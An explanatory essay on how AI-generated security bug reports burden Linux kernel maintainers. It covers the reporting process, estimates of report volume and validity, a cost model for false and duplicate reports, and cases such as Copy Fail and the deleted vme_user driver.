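# AI-generated bug reports and the time of Linux kernel developers

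## What the December 2026 article argued, and how Linux handles bug reports

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls a computer's hardware and memory and enforces the permissions that keep one user or program away from another's data. Phones, web servers, banks and air traffic control all run on it. About 2,000 developers work on it in a year, according to *How the development process works* in the kernel's documentation. They work mostly by e-mail and in public, and they rely on outsiders to report bugs. Some of those outsiders now ask an AI language model to find security holes in the kernel's source code and send in whatever it returns. "AI slop" is the pejorative for AI output that people pass on without checking. People use the term for bug reports, patches (proposed changes to the code) and comments on other people's patches, although each makes a different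 kind of work for the recipient.

Scott Donaldson's *AI Slop Is Wasting Open Source Developers' Time* (2026), a column published by the website LinuxLinks on 1 December, criticizes AI-generated bug reports. It responded to kernel news from the previous weekend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, had asked Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, to delete a driver called vme_user, which apparently had no users but kept attracting AI-generated reports of supposed security holes. Torvalds's next test version, Linux 7.4-rc5, removed the driver and revised the instructions for people who use AI to find bugs. Donaldson thought it absurd that some of the world's most accomplished developers had to tell people to investigate a bug before reporting it.

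### Donaldson's argument

Donaldson's complaint is that senders of security reports create work for developers while doing little themselves. Somebody spends thirty seconds generating a report, and a developer then spends two hours investigating and dismissing it. The sender looks busy "at somebody else's expense". Donaldson offered these times as an illustration, without measurements, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures. A conscientious maintainer who reads the words "security vulnerability" has to work out whether anyone can reach the code in the way the report describes, and what happens if they can. By then the sender may have moved on to another project.

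Donaldson wants projects to close unverified AI-generated security reports and block persistent offenders. He does not object to AI finding genuine bugs, and he considers it a worthwhile contribution when someone verifies a finding, explains the problem and helps to test a fix. This puts him somewhere in the middle of the reader poll that accompanied the column, whose options ran from accepting every AI-generated report to rejecting them all. A fluent report can look the same whether or not the reporter checked the finding, and the column does not explain how a maintainer would recognise an unverified one before doing some of the investigating.

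He anticipated the objection that a hard line would frighten off newcomers. He replied that an inexperienced user who reports a crash others can reproduce is doing something quite different from a person who churns out speculation about code they don't understand. He would take three badly worded sentences from someone who uses an application over three pages of well-formatted drivel from someone who has never installed it. This answers part of the objection, because it protects newcomers who have a crash to show, but it does less for a beginner who used a chatbot in good faith, believed it, and didn't know what checking would involve.

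The column ends by predicting that good developers will quit. Donaldson pictured someone who maintains a small project in their spare time, sits down after dinner to write a feature, and finds a pile of dubious reports from strangers instead. After enough such evenings, they might take up another hobby. This is an opinion column, and he named nobody who had left. He also conceded that the kernel has considerable commercial backing, which the developer of a clipboard manager or a music player probably lacks. The kernel prompted the column, but the prediction mostly concerns much smaller projects.

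### From discovery to release

Nobody knows the whole kernel, which Kroah-Hartman put at 40 million lines of code in a 2026 podcast interview with OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation. Its developers divide it into subsystems such as networking, memory management and video, and most subsystems have a maintainer, who decides which changes to that part to accept. A person who finds a bug has to find the right maintainer first. A file in the source code lists the maintainers, and a small script searches the list by file name.

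*Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists four things that every security report should include: the exact version affected, a description of the problem with traces of it happening, the conditions it depends on, and a reproducer, which is code or steps that trigger the bug so that others can confirm it and test a fix. The developers also welcome a guess at the faulty function and a proposed fix. Kroah-Hartman told OpenSSF that he would much rather receive a broken patch than none, since even a wrong one gives the developers something to work from.

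The reproducer is the most important part of a report. The kernel's rules treat an issue that nobody can reproduce as one that nobody can exploit, and so not as a security bug. That rule is sensible for sorting reports, but less reliable for judging whether a bug can be exploited. NoisyTCP, a flaw in the kernel's networking code that became public in November 2026, depends on unlucky timing when several receive queues handle the same connection. According to OpenNET's *NoisyTCP* (2026), an attack took between five seconds and two minutes in a virtual machine, but 14 hours against a web server running on the host system itself. A tester who spent only an afternoon on the second set-up would have dismissed the bug because they could not reproduce it.

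Next the reporter chooses between a public and a private route. Ordinary bugs go to a mailing list, an e-mail forum that is usually open to all. The developers prefer this because a fix worked out among a few people in private gets less testing and may break uses that none of them thought of. The private route is the address security@kernel.org, known as the security list. It exists for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, that give an attacker powers they should not have on a correctly configured production system, and that threaten many users. Most of what arrives there is ordinary bugs. (Bugs found with AI have a rule of their own: reporters must treat them as public from the start.)

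Mistakenly sending a report to the public list can be worse. In October 2026 Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, appears to have accidentally posted several unpatched kernel flaws there, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Two of them had severity scores of 9.0 out of 10 and could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

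A handful of core developers read the security list. Kroah-Hartman (2023), in *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, said the team dated from 2005 and that he had been a member from the beginning. The team mainly triages reports, checking whether each one is valid, new, serious and sent to the right people. Kroah-Hartman told OpenSSF that if nobody on the list knows the code in question, they add the right maintainer to the e-mail thread. Maintainers who are added often enough are invited to join the team, which reflects poorly on their subsystems.

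Once a sound fix exists, the team prefers to release it immediately. The reporter or an affected company can ask for an embargo (a period of secrecy) of up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. The team agrees only if vendors need the time to test the fix and coordinate its roll-out.

The fix is a patch, which its author usually posts to a public list without labeling it as a security fix. Other developers comment, the author revises, and the maintainer adds the result to their own copy of the kernel source. Torvalds then pulls changes from the maintainers' copies. Only he can merge code into the main version, but he selects very little of it himself. He directly chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one older release, 2.6.38. For the rest he trusted the maintainers, who in turn trust other maintainers below them.

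Torvalds accepts new features during a merge window of about two weeks. He then issues a test version, or release candidate, roughly once a week for six to ten weeks, and takes little except fixes. Linux 7.4-rc5 was the fifth release candidate for version 7.4. Fixes for significant bugs also go into updates of the stable versions already in use, but only after Torvalds has merged them.

The bug usually receives a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, only then. A separate team assigns CVEs generously because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when the fix goes in. Kroah-Hartman said that there are about 35 fixes a day and that a third of them get a CVE. NoisyTCP received CVE-2026-99288. The fault had entered the kernel with version 4.3 in 2015, and the fix appeared in stable releases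 6.12.117, 6.18.63 and 7.3.4.

### Who does the work, and why they cannot ignore a claim

Donaldson's example of a developer whose evening is spoiled only partly fits the kernel. Kroah-Hartman has earned his living from Linux since the late 1990s, and large companies employ people to contribute to it. But most maintainers have day jobs that compete for time with reviewing what strangers send them, which is why the Linux kernel documentation asks contributors to be persistent. Kroah-Hartman urges companies to let maintainers do this work on company time. He described a scale that kernel developers use to rate employers, from those that forbid contributions to those that pay maintainers to work on whatever they like.

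Members of the security list act as individuals, whoever employs them, and may not tell their employers about a bug before it is resolved, according to an LWN news item on Kroah-Hartman's account of the team. LinuxBot reposted the item on the linux.org forum.

Kroah-Hartman was fairly calm about whether AI-generated reports would overwhelm the kernel, which has a large group of developers who can divide the reports among themselves. He worried about smaller projects, and his interviewer pointed to those with only one maintainer, who may lack the time or expertise to handle the reports. Donaldson's column reaches a similar conclusion.

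A report that alleges a vulnerability may be right, which is a problem for paid and volunteer maintainers alike. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, exploited a flaw in the kernel's TCP code to run commands with full administrator rights on servers that use multipath TCP, an extension that spreads a connection over several network routes. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat's enterprise system still lacked fixes. A second flaw, NoisyTCP, allows an outsider with no account on a server to knock it offline, and it went unnoticed for eleven years, according to iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years*. Networking code is among the most heavily used in the kernel, so these recent cases give maintainers reason to doubt that somebody would already have noticed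 a reported bug if it were real.

The maintainer also cannot settle the matter with a quick look. Kroah-Hartman cited a researcher's view that it is almost impossible to work out whether a given bug is exploitable, because the answer depends on how each system is set up and what it is for. Investigating a bad report takes one developer some hours, which is far less harmful than ignoring a good one and leaving a hole on a very large number of machines. If a stranger found that hole with a commercial chatbot, an attacker can find it too.

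The security team's members "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability", and *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November rewrite of the rules kept this sentence. Willy Tarreau, another team member, praised the subsystem maintainers for the same attitude in *Nice post!* (2026), which he posted on the news site LWN as wtarreau. He wrote that he might have expected them to be bored or annoyed by reports of low importance, but that every time they answered quickly and gave the issue top priority. Careless reports take up a lot of developers' time because maintainers respond this way.

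Donaldson's proposal is closer to existing practice than his tone suggests. Security reports reach the kernel developers only by e-mail, so they have no ticket to close, and the equivalent is not replying. Well before the column appeared, the developers had acknowledged in the Linux kernel documentation that overload sometimes forced maintainers to ignore poor AI-assisted reports.

### What a language model can tell from source code

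A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Its training material includes source code, old bug reports, vulnerability announcements and the accompanying patches. Kroah-Hartman calls the way these models find bugs pattern matching, and considers it related to methods that kernel developers have used for over a decade, for instance to identify patches that look like bug fixes. He has run scripts that search the current code for places where mistakes from old CVEs remain, and they found some.

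Suppose a driver has a function that copies data from a user's program into a buffer, an area of memory reserved for 4,096 bytes. The function copies as many bytes as the program requests, and nothing in the function checks that number. The model's training data contains many examples of this pattern, called a buffer overflow, which can let an attacker overwrite neighbouring memory. The model can name the flaw and point to the line. Reports also follow patterns, so it can write the rest of the report, including an impact section and a severity rating, without the kernel ever being run.

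A fuzzer, the older kind of automated bug-finder, instead feeds odd inputs to running code until something breaks, so its user starts from an actual failure. Kroah-Hartman noted that fuzzers were also hard to set up, and that AI tools are easier for other people to run.

A more careful user has the model write a reproducer and then runs it on a current kernel. AI tools can often do this, and the kernel's rules call for it. Without that step, whether the report about the unchecked copy is right depends on facts that may lie outside the code the model was given, and there are four possible outcomes.

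An AI-generated report of a missing check may be true, in which case an ordinary user can call the function and the kernel needs a fix. Kroah-Hartman said that the reports he used to get were slop and easy to recognise. In the month or two before the interview, he began to receive real ones, well written and sometimes with a patch attached. He did not know what had changed, but other open source projects had told him of the same shift.

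The report may be false. Perhaps another function, in a file that wasn't in the model's input, rejects any request above 4,096 bytes before the copy begins, so the code matches the pattern but isn't dangerous. Some false reports have even less basis. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer posting as brauner, complained about messages to the security list that presented normal system behaviour as a vulnerability. A reply to his post described reports to systemd, a separate Linux project, that had reproducers using commands that do not exist and a row of Xs where the CVE number should have been. Kroah-Hartman, as gregkh, wrote that he was getting several language-model "reports" a week from people who had not tested whether their proposed changes did anything.

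Maintainers can quickly dismiss crude inventions like these. Plausible false reports take longer, because a maintainer has to trace every path into the function to show that the check exists. Donaldson's demand for verification works best against these reports, since a reporter who tries to trigger a bug that isn't there will fail.

The report may also describe a real mistake in the code that no attacker the kernel defends against can gain anything from. Perhaps only an administrator can open the device, and an administrator already controls the machine. The kernel developers' written threat model states which attackers and situations they defend against. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, classifies a bug that helps only someone who has already broken through another protection as a weakness, which is not a vulnerability on its own. Another copy of the documentation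 gives the example of debugfs, a debugging facility closed to ordinary users. If an administrator gives someone access to it, that person's access is not a breach.

Kroah-Hartman gave the example of lsusb, a small tool he maintains that lists the USB devices attached to a computer. People have sent him security reports because they could make it crash. He agreed that it crashes, but said this affects only the user who chose to run it.

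Code can also be out of reach because hardly anyone runs it. Kroah-Hartman estimates that a laptop uses two to three million of the kernel's 40 million lines, but a language model can read the rest just as easily. People also read such code. In June 2026 Yousef Alhouseen proposed a patch for vme_user after reading through the driver's code; his e-mails do not mention AI. The reviewer, Dan Carpenter, saw two bug fixes in it, one of them for the driver accepting any value as a size. Alhouseen had no VME hardware and had run only automatic checks on the patch's formatting and style. He withdrew the patch to rework it.

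Reports of this kind are a problem for Donaldson's rule because the reporter may have honestly verified the bug, with a reproducer that works whenever an administrator runs it, and still have sent the security list a report that belongs on a public list.

The last possibility is that the developers already know about the bug. Someone else may have reported the unchecked copy yesterday, or the model may have read an older version of the file and missed a fix made last week. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation shows that bugs developers had already fixed made up a significant part of security reports even before the kernel's rules mentioned AI. AI adds to the duplication because many people give the same code to the same few models and get the same answers, often on the same day. In a May 2026 post quoted in *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026),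 Torvalds complained that this was causing "enormous duplication" on the security list. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports and telling people that a bug had been fixed a week earlier.

A reporter can check the current source to see whether a bug has already been fixed, but can't see a report that someone else sent to a private list that morning. Ten people who have each verified the same bug will therefore still send ten reports.

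## How many reports arrive, how many are real, and what they cost

### The flow to the security list

In a comment from late March 2026, reproduced by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who reads reports sent to the kernel's security list, estimated that the list had received two or three a week about two years earlier. Over the following year the rate rose to perhaps ten a week, and Tarreau attributed the whole increase to AI slop, meaning careless reports. From the beginning of 2026, five to ten reports arrived every day, with Tuesdays and Fridays the worst. Using the midpoint of each range, that is fifteen to twenty times the original rate, depending on whether weekends count. The security team had to bring in more maintainers to help.

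Tarreau was estimating from memory, and he hedged the older figures with "maybe" and "probably". He is well placed to know, but he published no log that outsiders could check. His figures also cover only one e-mail address, so they leave out reports sent straight to a maintainer or a public list. More reports have probably taken those routes since May. *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), a set of changes to the kernel's rules, proposed on 3 May that regular reporters stop copying the security team on every message to a large group of maintainers. The rules also now treat bugs found with AI as public. The security list could therefore receive fewer reports while the total number kept rising.

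On 17 May, two weeks after Tarreau's proposal, Torvalds wrote in his notes for the test version Linux 7.1-rc4 that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". LWN quoted the passage in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. In it, he called the work of forwarding the reports and answering duplicates "entirely pointless churn", but he didn't say that the reports were false.

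Torvalds also did not think that Linux was in danger of collapse. At a conference in Minneapolis the same month, he said, like Kroah-Hartman, that the kernel could cope but smaller projects might not (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). The word "unmanageable" referred to handling this kind of report on a private mailing list.

Some parts of the kernel receive far more reports than others. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, the abstract of a keynote for a networking conference in July, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that networking was "taking the brunt" of a flood of "security" bug reports (the quotation marks around "security" are his). His slides for a talk of the same name show that one way the security team has adapted is through funding for a full-time developer to help with its mailing list.

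### Why the CVE count is a different measure

In late August 2026 Kroah-Hartman posted a chart of CVEs per kernel release, and most news coverage used its counts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, the count was roughly 500 through much of the Linux 6.x series, passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. The headline's 2,000 was a projection for version 7.3.

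The number of kernel CVEs has risen, but it doesn't measure how many reports maintainers receive. If ten people report the same bug and five others report bugs that don't exist, maintainers receive fifteen reports, fix one bug, and the kernel's CVE team issues one CVE. If a developer runs an AI tool over their own part of the code and fixes twenty bugs that nobody had reported, up to twenty CVEs could follow without a single report. The Linux kernel documentation describes CVE assignment as independent of the process for reporting security bugs.

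In May, Kroah-Hartman told the journalist Vaughan-Nichols that he could see no real increase in actual bug fixes. But version 7.0 was already out by then, and on his later chart it had about twice as many CVEs as the releases before it. Both can be true if developers were fixing about as many bugs as before and a larger share of the fixes now looked relevant to security. The discrepancy may also just reflect an offhand answer.

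Publication dates are even less informative. In July the CVE team published 432 kernel CVEs in little more than a day, which alarmed system administrators. Kroah-Hartman explained that he had been catching up on a public review queue over a weekend, after six weeks of conferences and holidays, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days*. The chart avoids that problem by grouping CVEs under kernel releases, but some readers asked whether the newest releases were full of new bugs. The chart counts vulnerabilities fixed, many of them old. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, replied that more CVEs originated in version 5.15 than in any other release.

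The count is also a poor guide to severity. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) described the vast majority of the CVEs as low-priority or confined to obsolete drivers and features, but gave no breakdown. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), Sultan Alsawaf, who works on the kernel at the Linux vendor CIQ, sorted all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of July and concluded that none was an emergency for the industry as a whole. Alsawaf wrote detailed entries for nine that were serious for particular set-ups, such as a server that rents out encrypted virtual machines to strangers, and gave a one-line reason for not hurrying on each of the other 472.

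Alsawaf sorted the CVEs with a chain of Claude models for about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. The models at first rated two harmless bugs as serious, and a later round of checking caught this. Any one of the 472 dismissals could therefore be wrong, and Alsawaf pointed out that a few of them concern real memory errors on ordinary systems. But even if the number of dangerous CVEs were several times the nine that weren't dismissed, it would still be a small share of the 481. Kroah-Hartman's rule of thumb is that only about 10% of kernel CVEs touch files that a given organisation uses.

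A third quantity, the number of patches, also gets mixed up with the other two. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, wrote during the development of Linux 7.3 that "we are completely overwhelmed", and Tom's Hardware put the phrase in its headline as a reaction to CVE discoveries. Kicinski was writing about patches. He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 that his team had handled for the next release were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI, which comes to somewhere between 216 and 324. Patches like these take up a reviewer's time whether or not anyone sent a bug report first. (In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, fixes have since overtaken reports.)

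### From slop to mostly real reports

People who call AI reports worthless and people who call them excellent are often describing different months. In 2025 Kroah-Hartman joked that it had been zero days since the kernel security team last received an AI-hallucinated report. LWN printed the joke as its *Quote of the week* (2025), along with his estimate that such reports averaged about one a week, which he thought was probably not bad compared with other projects. In the full post, written under the name gregkh, he also mentioned one reporter who had provided a patch, and concluded that it was not all doom and gloom.

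The year looks worse from Tarreau's figures. If the rate rose from two or three reports a week to ten, and slop made up the whole difference, the list was getting seven or eight bad reports a week, and at most about a quarter of all reports were useful. The rate may have climbed during 2025, after Kroah-Hartman's post. The two men may also have been counting different things, since "slop" can include three pages about a real but trivial mistake, whereas a hallucinated report describes something that doesn't exist.

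The shift from slop to real reports that Kroah-Hartman noticed seems to have happened in late February 2026. In *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), an interview published on 26 March, he said that the world had "switched" about a month earlier. He could only guess that the tools had improved or that many more people and companies had started looking. Within days of the interview, Tarreau wrote that most of the reports on the list were now correct. The two statements support each other less than they seem to, because both men were reading the same mail, but both had complained about slop before and had no obvious reason to flatter the people sending the reports.

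Neither of them gave a percentage. The closest figure comes from an experiment Kroah-Hartman ran with what he called a really stupid prompt. An AI tool returned 60 supposed problems in the kernel, with a fix for each. About two-thirds of the patches were right, although they still needed tidying and better descriptions. The other third were wrong, but he thought even these pointed to a relatively real problem. This was a single run, and an expert with decades of experience was there to identify the bad fixes.

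Kroah-Hartman's later estimates sound more severe. In his slides from the summer, he wrote that even the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time. In August he announced how he would treat AI-written patches for staging, the area for drivers that are not yet up to the kernel's standards. He wrote in the announcement that language models had become very good at finding suspect code, but that at least a third of their results were "flat out wrong or harmful" (quoted in Linux Magazine's *NEWS*, 2026).

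Kroah-Hartman was judging model output before anyone had checked it, whereas Tarreau was judging the reports that reached the security list, so the difference between their assessments doesn't show that reports got worse again between March and August. A reporter can test each finding and discard the bad ones, or forward everything and leave the maintainer to sort it. If the models are right about two-thirds or three-quarters of the time, most reports on the list would probably be correct even if reporters did little checking.

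Complaints continued through the spring, but their subject shifted. In a set of changes on 3 May, Tarreau wrote that AI-assisted reports nobody had checked by hand often lacked context and speculated about consequences, and that they wasted maintainers' time. The same changes included a statement that most of what the security team receives is ordinary bugs. This is compatible with what he wrote in March, since an ordinary bug is still a real one.

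By late May, Torvalds was making a similar point about fixes. In his notes for Linux 7.1-rc5, which Thorsten Leemhuis reposted, he wrote that many incoming changes were fixes, but so irrelevant that they could wait for the next merge window. He did not blame AI in that passage, but his remark fits the rest of the evidence from 2026, in which maintainers complain less about nonexistent bugs and more about bugs that hardly matter.

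None of these statements is a count. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, has tracked what share of its reports are valid, and a similar record for the kernel would resolve much of the uncertainty. For now, the best available description is that most of the reports that reached the security list in spring 2026 were valid, and the best guess for 2025 is a quarter or less.

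### The same bug from several people

Tarreau wrote in March that the list now received the same bug from two different people every day, which had never happened before. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect at OpenSSF, told Vaughan-Nichols in May that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. At five to ten reports a day, that would be 1.5 to 3 duplicates, which is consistent with Tarreau's account.

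Some of the increase in duplicates comes from the volume of reports alone, because the number of pairs that could match grows much faster than the number of reports. Three reports in a week make three pairs, while fifty make 1,225. If the kernel contained 1,000 bugs that these tools could find, and each reporter found one at random, then with three reports a week, two people would find the same bug in the same week about once in six years. With fifty, it would happen slightly more than once a week.

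The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the comparison helps explain why experienced developers had never seen this before. Chance alone would produce about one coincidence a week in this example, but Tarreau reported seeing them every day. The number of easily found bugs may be much smaller than 1,000, and people are almost certainly not searching at random. A researcher working by hand might spend weeks on obscure code that interested nobody else, but people who rely on the same few models tend to end up looking at the same code. Torvalds said that if you found a bug with AI, "100 other people also found it with AI".

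The second person to find a bug can see the first report if it is on a public list, and can then stay quiet or add a better reproducer to the existing thread. When reports go to the private list, the security team has to tell each later reporter separately that the bug is already known.

Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped that the flood of reports was clearing a long backlog. In *Significant raise of reports*, an LWN reply dated 31 March, rgmoore (2026) agreed, and added that this would work only if developers examined new code just as closely before merging it. Duplicate reports cannot show how much of the backlog is left. Heavy duplication might mean that easy bugs are running out, but reporters who all use similar tools would find the same bugs even if plenty remained.

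In another part of the comment, reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau predicted that software would end up much better, after "a huge mess" lasting perhaps a few years. In July, Kroah-Hartman expected the mess to last at least eighteen months and said that the number of bugs found by language models was still rising.

### What false reports cost for each real one

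Whether these reports are worth a maintainer's time depends heavily on what share of them are real. Donaldson's figure of two hours to dismiss a bad report can serve as an illustration, but nobody has measured the true average, and a crudely fabricated report takes far less time to dismiss.

Call the share of real reports *p*. Out of 100 reports, 100 × *p* are real and 100 × (1 − *p*) are false, and each false one takes two hours. Dividing the wasted hours by the number of real bugs gives

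hours lost per real bug = 2(1 − *p*) / *p*

If 5% of reports are real, a maintainer dismisses nineteen false reports for every real one and loses 38 hours, about a working week. The loss per real report falls to two hours if half are real, and to half an hour if 80% are. Raising the share of real reports from 5% to 50% therefore saves 36 hours per real bug, while raising it from 50% to 80% saves only another hour and a half.

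Duplicates increase the time lost per bug because somebody has to answer each one and because they leave fewer different bugs to spread the lost hours over. Suppose 80 of 100 reports are real. The 20 false ones take 40 hours. If 30% of the real ones are duplicates, which is Robinson's figure, those 24 take another 12 hours at half an hour each. The half hour is another assumption, and covers recognising the bug, finding the earlier discussion and writing back. The total is 52 lost hours for 56 different bugs, or about 56 minutes per bug.

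| Share of reports that are real | Hours lost per real bug, false reports only | Hours lost per different bug, with 30% duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 54.5 |
| 25% | 6 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The row for 25% is roughly the security list in 2025, going by Tarreau's estimates, and in spring 2026 the list was somewhere between the last two rows. The time lost per real bug had therefore fallen a long way, but the total time lost probably had not. Ten reports a week with a quarter of them real means fifteen hours spent on false reports. Fifty a week with 80% real means twenty hours on false reports and another six on duplicates. The team would get 28 different bugs for those 26 hours, compared with two or three for fifteen hours the year before, but it would still be busier than ever, even before anyone started to fix the bugs. If only slightly more than half of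 the reports were real, the false ones alone would take up to fifty hours a week, so paying for a full-time developer looks like a sensible response.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Donaldson's rule of closing unverified reports. Suppose a maintainer can spot and close an unverified report in five minutes, and the rule closes every false report but also one real report in ten. Those real reports would come from honest people who could not get a reproducer to work, as might easily have happened with NoisyTCP and its 14-hour wait.

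When only 5% of reports are real, the rule saves the maintainer about 182 hours per 100 reports and loses half a real bug on average, which is more than 360 hours saved for each real bug lost. When 80% are real, it saves about 38 hours and loses eight real bugs, or less than five hours saved for each. On these assumptions, the rule was easy to defend for the kernel in 2025 and much harder to defend a few months later. It is still easy to defend for projects that receive mostly false reports.

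Closing unverified reports doesn't reduce the time spent on verified duplicates. If 100 other people sent in the same bug, answering them at half an hour each would take 50 hours, more than the 38 hours developers spend on false reports per real bug at the worst rate in the table. The remedy for duplicates is to make reports visible to other reporters.

The formula also gives every real bug the same weight, although finding a hole that lets any user take over a shared server is well worth a working week, while a crash in a driver that nobody loads isn't worth half an hour. If most of the correct reports on the security list describe ordinary bugs, as Tarreau wrote in May, the time spent per security bug is well above the figures in the table. The ordinary bugs still need fixing, though, so time spent on them isn't wasted like time spent on imaginary bugs.

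### A real flaw found with AI

If developers reject a report of a real bug, the bug stays in the kernel, where an attacker with the same tools could find it. Kroah-Hartman describes in his slides how an unnamed party pointed AI agents at 200 targets for three days. The search cost $10,000 and produced 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 each. A criminal group could afford that as easily as a security company. He also reports that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that attacks typically began a week before a fix was available.

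The clearest example from the kernel is Copy Fail, a bug that had been there since 2017. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it with Xint Code, the company's AI tool for analysing source code, and reported it to the kernel security team on 23 March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*, the team started work on a patch within days and assigned CVE-2026-31431 on 22 April. Kernel CVEs normally follow a fix, so the patch was probably available by then.

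The Copy Fail flaw allowed someone with an ordinary account on a machine to gain full administrator rights. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a notice to staff dated 30 April, warned that the flaw affected most varieties of Linux. It recommended patching or protecting shared machines and servers that run containers (isolated packages of software that share a kernel) as soon as possible. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using (Borecraft, 2026).

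Kroah-Hartman did not consider such flaws especially serious. In the interview of 26 March, three days after Lee's report, he called the new AI findings "tiny things". In May he told Vaughan-Nichols that the recent named vulnerabilities were very minor because few systems now have untrusted users. That is fair for a laptop with one user, but a university that gives thousands of students accounts on shared machines does have untrusted users, as does a company that runs its customers' containers.

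The known attacks on Copy Fail came after Theori had published it, so the case does not prove that attackers would have found it on their own. Duplicate reports are better evidence. Two or three well-meaning strangers regularly report the same bug in the same week, so attackers are probably finding the same bugs too. Duplicates are tiresome to handle, but they are also a reason to fix the real bugs quickly.

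This objection is decisive against ignoring everything that comes from an AI tool. It has less force against Donaldson, who wants to reject only reports that nobody has verified. Lee was a professional at a company that sells this kind of analysis, and his report would very probably have met Donaldson's standard. The difficult case is a beginner who finds a flaw like Copy Fail, describes it badly and cannot demonstrate it. Severity scores would not help a maintainer notice that flaw. Alsawaf cited Copy Fail's score of 7.8 out of 10 as an example of how poorly such scores separate the flaws that matter from those that affect almost nobody.

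## A driver deleted to stop the reports

Copy Fail mattered because so many machines ran the faulty code. The vme_user driver, whose removal prompted Donaldson's column, also had real flaws, but Kroah-Hartman believed nobody ran it. He dealt with the reports by having the code deleted.

### How the driver ended up in staging

A bus is a set of shared connections through which the parts of a computer exchange data. VME, which dates from 1981, is a bus for industrial computers built from circuit boards that plug into a common backplane in a rack. An engineer can add a board that reads sensors or controls a motor without replacing the other boards. A bridge chip connects VME to the Linux machine's PCI bus, the kind found in ordinary PCs. The vme_user driver let a normal program read and write the memory of other boards. The program could also give those boards access to a region of the Linux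 machine's own memory.

The driver came from GE Fanuc, a maker of industrial controls. Welch (2009), in *Staging*, submitted it to the staging area. Kroah-Hartman, in *Staging*, the note to a 2012 change, moved the supporting VME code into the main part of the kernel and expected the driver to follow "soon, hopefully", but it never did. Bergmann (2022), in *vme*, wrote that maintenance had effectively stopped in 2017 and that every later change came from kernel-wide cleanups. Bergmann moved the remaining code back into staging and lowered its official status from "Maintained" to "Odd fixes". The staging directory then held vme_user, the shared VME code, a driver for the Tsi148 bridge chip (already out of production) and a fake bridge for developers without VME hardware.

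In September 2024, in a request that Torvalds merged for Linux 6.12-rc1, Kroah-Hartman called the vme_user driver "the one major bright spot" in staging for "code that people rely on" and praised the development work going into it. Two years later Kroah-Hartman, the person best placed to know, wrote that nobody used it. He may have learned more in the meantime, or his earlier praise may have been a generous remark about a round of clean-ups.

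### Three fixes for one flaw

On 14 May 2026, Rion Kiguchi posted the fourth version of a fix for the vme_user driver, with a line crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for assistance. When the driver starts, it sets aside a 128 KiB buffer for each window. A program then chooses the window's size, and according to Kiguchi, nothing compared that size with the buffer's. A program that asked for 256 KiB could therefore read and write 128 KiB of kernel memory beyond the end of the buffer.

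A window of size zero was worse, because every read or write then passed the driver's position check. The driver compared each position with the window's size minus one. The size is an unsigned number, which can't be negative, so zero minus one wraps around to the largest value the type can hold. Kiguchi's patch rejected sizes of zero and sizes larger than the buffer.

Kroah-Hartman answered a week later with a link to review comments on another website, Sashiko, but gave no opinion on whether the flaw was real. The patch added only a couple of checks and was already in its fourth version. According to Kiguchi's notes, the earlier changes included adding the check for zero, deleting stray spaces, and removing the tags that mark a patch as a fix for the stable kernels.

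The flaw was real. In June, Tautschnig, in *[PATCH v2] staging*, reported the same overflow, found with CodeQL and CBMC, two conventional analysis tools that trace how a user-supplied value can affect later code. He then ran the driver on the fake bridge with the kernel's memory-error detector on, which caught a write of 262,144 bytes to a buffer half that size. He traced the mistake to Welch's original change, so it had been in the kernel for nearly seventeen years.

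Alhouseen's patch, which he withdrew on 25 June, dealt with the same missing check. While reviewing it, Carpenter noticed another bug, which the patch didn't fix. The code didn't check the window's address either, and by his reading this let a user reach any memory. Carpenter first thought the two bugs Alhouseen had tackled affected only the fake bridge, but six minutes later he corrected himself, saying they seemed to affect the Tsi148 driver too, by a more convoluted route. Although he is an experienced reviewer, he was initially wrong about whether the bugs mattered on real hardware, which is what a maintainer most needs to know about a report like this.

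Three people proposed fixes for the same flaw within six weeks, and only Kiguchi credited an AI model. Kiguchi's patch was on a public list throughout, but that helps only if people search the list. Donaldson's demand for verification would not have helped much either, because Tautschnig had verified the bug about as thoroughly as anyone could without the hardware.

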